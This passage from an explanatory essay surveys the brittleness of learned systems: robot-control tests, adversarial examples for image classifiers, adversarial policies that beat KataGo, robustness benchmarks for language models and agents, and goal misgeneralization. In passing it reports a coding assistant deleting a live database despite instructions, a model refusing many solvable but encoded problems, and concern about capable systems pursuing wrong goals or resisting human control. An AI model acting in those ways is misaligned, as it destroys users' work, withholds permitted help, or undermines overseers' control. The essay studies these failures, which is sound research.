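Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, provide a useful check. They used four general-purpose AI models to control simulated arms without any demonstrations of the tasks. The model looks at the camera images and chooses where the hand should go. Software then carries out the movement and reports the result, and the model decides what to do next. These are the scores, in percent, with partial credit for completed steps:

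| What changed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 96 | 97 | 86 |
| Background and lighting | 84 | 80 | 81 | 78 |
| Camera position | 85 | 86 | 77 | 72 |
| Image quality | 68 | 18 | 76 | 60 |
| Wording of the instruction | 86 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| Arm's starting pose | 79 | 83 | 84 | 80 |

All 20 scores fell even though these models had no demonstrated movements to memorize, so narrow training can't be the only cause. But most of the losses were between 6 and 20 points, much smaller than the worst losses in 2025. The exception was image quality, where the changes included missing frames and a partly covered lens, which aren't small changes.

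Broad training didn't give these models an advantage over specialized ones. They lost 13 to 25 points on average across the five kinds of change, while the four specialized robot policies on the same leaderboard lost 3 to 14. However, the specialized policies' developers may have trained them on similar changes. Huang and colleagues ran each case only once, so small differences between models mean little.

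The general-purpose models are also far too slow for many uses. GPT-6 Astra averaged 32 minutes per task on a set of ten simple tasks. An arm that stops to look again after every movement has more chance to correct its errors than one that must act continuously, so these results may not carry over to faster control.

A more direct test would change one thing at a time around a real arm running a policy that was trained on many robots and places but had no final training on the test tasks. No test of this kind appears to have been published. *RoboArena* (2025) comes close by testing seven broadly trained policies on real arms in many places, but it was designed to rank the policies, not to measure how much a single change lowers their performance.

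## Whether the pattern extends to other learned systems

A robot arm that can't tip over may still fail after someone moves its camera, so brittleness doesn't depend on balance. Some people go further and treat the falling robot as typical of learned systems in general, which would then do well in demonstrations and fail without warning in use. That inference needs four premises:

1. Training optimizes the system for a limited set of conditions.
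2. Ordinary tests sample the same conditions, so they don't reveal what happens elsewhere.
3. Outside those conditions, the system fails abruptly and in ways that are hard to foresee.
4. Real use goes outside those conditions.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it meets in use. The first premise is true of nearly every learned system, because no training set covers everything. The second is true of many standard tests, such as the original LIBERO tasks. The third and fourth don't follow from the first two, because a system may cope with conditions it never trained on, or may rarely meet them. Image classifiers, Go programs and language models are useful test cases because researchers have searched hard for failures in all three.

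### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that names what a picture shows. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Such a picture is called an *adversarial example*. In a common test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

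Random changes of the same size do much less harm, and a simplified classifier shows why. Suppose it adds half of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, subtracts the other half, and labels the photograph "cat" if the total is positive. Random changes to the values mostly cancel out, so changes that all push the total the same way move it about 390 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but they also combine many small contributions. Similarly, the adversary that toppled ANYmal combined disturbances in a way that random tests almost never do.

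The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which adjusts the network to minimize this quantity:

average over training pictures of (largest error that any allowed change to the picture can cause)

Engineers can't check every allowed change, so they approximate the worst one by repeatedly altering the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error most. Classifiers trained on pictures altered this way resist attacks better but usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 classifiers published up to 2024. On ImageNet, 30 adversarially trained classifiers averaged 73.1 percent accuracy on unaltered photographs and 46.7 percent under attack. Ordinary classifiers of the same designs scored about 8.5 percentage points higher on unaltered photographs, but an ordinary classifier usually scores close to zero under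 attack. Bunzel looked up the ordinary scores instead of retraining each design, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

Researchers still disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, describes a situation in which it is. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using 10,000 weak clues. Each clue averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with random variation of about 1. A single clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06 toward the other animal makes that average wrong 99.9 percent of the time. If there is also one strong clue that is right 95 percent of the time and too large for the attacker to flip, a robust classifier has to rely on that clue alone. It gives up about 5 points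 of accuracy on unaltered pictures to avoid being wrong almost every time under attack.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape between two categories. If the attacker can change a picture by at most ε, a robust classifier's boundary can lie within a fixed multiple of ε or √ε of the best possible one, depending on how regular the best boundary is. This is consistent with the example of the weak clues, where typical cats and dogs differ by only 0.06 on each clue, so even a small shift of the boundary can misclassify many of them. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many pictures lie close to the boundary.

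Other researchers reject the idea that accuracy and robustness fundamentally conflict. Stutz and colleagues distinguish altered pictures that still resemble natural ones from those that don't, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). Engineers have also reduced the loss of accuracy by training on additional unlabelled pictures, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), but some loss remains. In Bunzel's comparison of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust one scored 93.6 percent on unaltered pictures and 75.3 percent under attack, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5 percent on unaltered pictures.

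Image classifiers therefore support the third premise well, since changes too small to see can cause complete failure. They support the fourth only where someone is likely to attack, because a camera almost never produces such changes by accident. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that a classifier that resists these attacks doesn't necessarily group pictures as people do.

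### Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The best programs learn by playing millions of games against themselves and play far better than any person. If great skill prevented brittleness, these programs should not be brittle. The rules also limit an attacker to legal moves, and a Go program doesn't have to give up accuracy for robustness, because the best possible play is also the hardest to exploit.

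Researchers had already trained adversaries against simulated humanoids in two-player contests, but those humanoids performed worse than people, so their weakness might have come from lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, tested a far more skilled program, KataGo, which is the strongest Go program whose code is public. An adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo won 97 percent of its games.

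The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by building a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround that group, and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't detect the danger, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. One of the researchers learned to play this way without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs.

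KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions like these. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The last column of the table gives the number of positions the program examined before each move. About 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

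| Defence | Games won by an adversary trained against it | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice on known traps, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on known traps, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The adversary's share of wins fell to 27 percent when the December 2023 version examined 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*. After the nine rounds of retraining, another new adversary won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Still, training the adversary that won 42 percent took only about a quarter of the computing used to train its opponent.

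Most of the new attacks were variations on the first, as KataGo's developer said of two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. A person who understands the trick can spot all these variations, but the program had to learn them separately. One attack of a different kind got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

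Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a program fully. When they retrained repeatedly, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. No defence published since then appears to withstand freshly trained adversaries.

KataGo shows that a highly skilled Go program can still be brittle. But its weakness went unnoticed through years of normal play because neither strong players nor other programs had a reason to set up the positions that expose it. Like the weaknesses of image classifiers, it matters only against an opponent who is looking for it.

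### Language models and reworded problems

Language models face distribution shift even without an attacker, because users word the same request in countless ways. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and some models scored up to 15 percent lower. When they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites other researchers who ran tests and attributed part of such losses to memorized problems.

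Newer models lose much less when only the names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. It solved 97.9 percent of the originals and 96.6 percent of the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 only the altered version. Kutakh didn't test the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, so the result doesn't show that this larger weakness has disappeared.

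*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on heavily altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some versions reversed the letters of each word, while others wrote the text in a zigzag or alternated it with the text of another problem. The instructions explained how to decode each version. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still performed well, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered problems. Models with public weights lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some versions.

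These changes don't alter the mathematics, but they aren't small disturbances of the kind found in ordinary use, since hardly anyone writes a question in a zigzag. Refusing to answer is also a milder failure than giving a confident wrong answer, just as sitting down is a milder failure for a robot than falling. In a more ordinary test from the same study, models had to solve several unrelated problems in one go. The public-weight models did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone.

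A language model can also be accurate without being robust to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that rate how well a robot's movements carry out an instruction. Some were accurate on average but gave the same movement a different rating when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning.

### Agents that use tools

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and measured robustness as follows:

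robustness = success rate with the disturbance / success rate without it, up to a maximum of 1

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed at random or returned their data in a different format. Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, though the newest generally did somewhat better. This may be surprising, since a tool failure seems like a larger disturbance than a reworded instruction.

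The agents were also inconsistent when nothing had changed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored a model's consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Scores remained low even for recent models. An agent that fails on a reworded task might therefore also have failed on a second run of the original, so comparing a single run of each version can make this variation look like brittleness.

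Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered the information that agents rely on. They removed something from the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the descriptions of the tools, or added something irrelevant or false. They did this for 25 professional tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark and 25 office-software tasks from Toolathlon. These are some of the scores, in percent:

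| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, unaltered | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

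All ten models lost performance on both benchmarks, mostly by a moderate amount. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest score on the unaltered APEX-Agents, lost nearly half of it. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models this could be chance.

An unaltered score of 28 percent on 25 tasks is seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 49 percent. Some of the alterations also made the task harder. On Toolathlon, by far the largest loss came from removing information from the user's request, so that the agent had to notice the gap and ask. That is a useful skill, but failing at it is different from failing because of a harmless change in wording.

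False information that caused no error message was especially damaging. Making a tool's description wrong lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents also caught silent errors less often than explicit ones.

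So the third premise holds only partly for language models. Small changes usually lower the accuracy of recent models but seldom reduce it to zero, and nobody can reliably predict the size of the drop from a model's normal score. The fourth premise is much better supported for language models than for Go, because users leave things out and documents go out of date without anyone meaning harm.

### One model with two scores

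In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the same benchmark of games, depending on the software that connected it to the test. This looks like brittleness, since the games were identical.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. It scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. Under the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other set-up also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

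Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar gap for an older model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once it could keep its reasoning and a condensed record. OpenAI explains that its models train with their earlier reasoning available and that its products also preserve it. The company has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured the gap for GPT-6 Astra.

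However, losing all unwritten thoughts after every move is not a small disturbance. A person who had to play that way would probably do worse too, and ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories. GPT-6 Astra also still functioned under the standard set-up, scoring 62.7 percent at the highest level of reasoning effort, 38.6 percent at the medium level and 17.5 percent at the low level. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level.

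The lower score is therefore better evidence of how well a model solves puzzles from its own notes than of how brittle it is. ARC Prize considers that task worth testing because every company's model faces the same conditions and because, in its view, a truly general system should be able to do it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between models is 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, both under the standard set-up.

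The standard test took the model outside the conditions it had trained for, while OpenAI's own products kept it inside them. The test therefore underestimated how well the model would perform in those products, whereas the usual argument is that tests overestimate performance in use. The lower score still matters to developers whose software discards the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says it has seen other testers make that mistake. To learn whether the model is brittle when it loses memory, testers would need to remove the memory a little at a time and see whether the score declines steadily or collapses. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports such a test.

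### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot that loses its balance has a fraction of a second to recover, whereas a language model can often reread its work and try again. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that some models, when given partial solutions that contained errors, found the errors and still reached the right answer.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time, each attempt is independent, and it can tell whether it has succeeded. Given up to three attempts, it will succeed 99.2 percent of the time. But retrying doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a false description of a tool, if the agent never notices its mistake, or if its first action can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Agents with that much power differ less from a falling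 robot.

Recovery can also require more processing. When tasks were altered, the average amount of text that one model, Hunyuan-3-High, processed in a successful run rose by 73 percent. A few very long runs caused the increase, while the typical run hardly changed. A customer who measured only the success rate would miss this increase.

The hand-designed controllers at the 2015 DARPA finals were brittle too, so learning isn't the only cause. An engineer who tunes a controller on a practice course also optimizes it for limited conditions. Showing that learning makes the problem worse would require comparing learned and hand-designed systems, and the walking experiments don't provide a good comparison.

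Training against an adversary has made walking robots sturdier with little loss of precision, but the same general method lowers image classifiers' accuracy by several points and leaves Go programs open to new attacks. Part of the difference is in how researchers judge success. They tested the G1 on real ground, which doesn't adapt to a robot's weaknesses, but tested KataGo against new opponents trained specifically to beat it. ANYmal faced only one such opponent after its retraining, and withstood it. If people in a crowd learned a reliable way to trip a patrol robot, the robot would be in a position more like KataGo's.

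### Losing an ability or pursuing the wrong aim

A learned system can fail in unfamiliar conditions either by losing its ability to act sensibly or by acting skilfully towards the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*.

Researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network still steered the character safely past the obstacles, but often ran to the right-hand end without collecting the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the network had no way to learn which one was the goal.

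Other games produced similar results. A network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Both networks moved through the maze competently.

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system earns little reward in new conditions and its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits aimless behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learned system that keeps the abilities it needs but uses them for an unintended goal.

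Robot falls are evidence about the first kind of failure. A humanoid that topples on a damp patch can no longer walk there, but its fall doesn't show whether it was trying to do the right thing. The same is true of the robots that got stuck in forests. KataGo's losses are probably of this kind too, since it misjudges whether its stones are safe, although it plays well elsewhere on the board.

Other robot failures are closer to the second kind. The arm picked up a can of soup because the can stood where the salad dressing used to be. It had kept its skill but chose the wrong object, much like the network that ran past the coin. The humanoids that kicked children also kept their balance and carried out their movements. But if they were following a fixed routine, they had no learned goal to misapply and just kept going in a situation where the routine was dangerous.

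Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable system can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes, whereas an incapable one mainly causes accidents. They are particularly concerned about future systems that might resist human control. Falling robots are poor evidence about whether a more capable system would have the right aims, or whether it would be too clumsy to do harm with the wrong ones.

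A remedy for one kind of failure can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions make it less likely to blunder in a new situation, but if it has the wrong goal, they also help it reach that goal.

More varied training can help with both. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often the network ignored it, just as domain randomization prepares a walking robot for different floors. But engineers have to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues had deliberately put the coin at the end of every level, so they knew to vary its position. In a real training set, nobody may notice that two things always occur together until the system is given one without the other.
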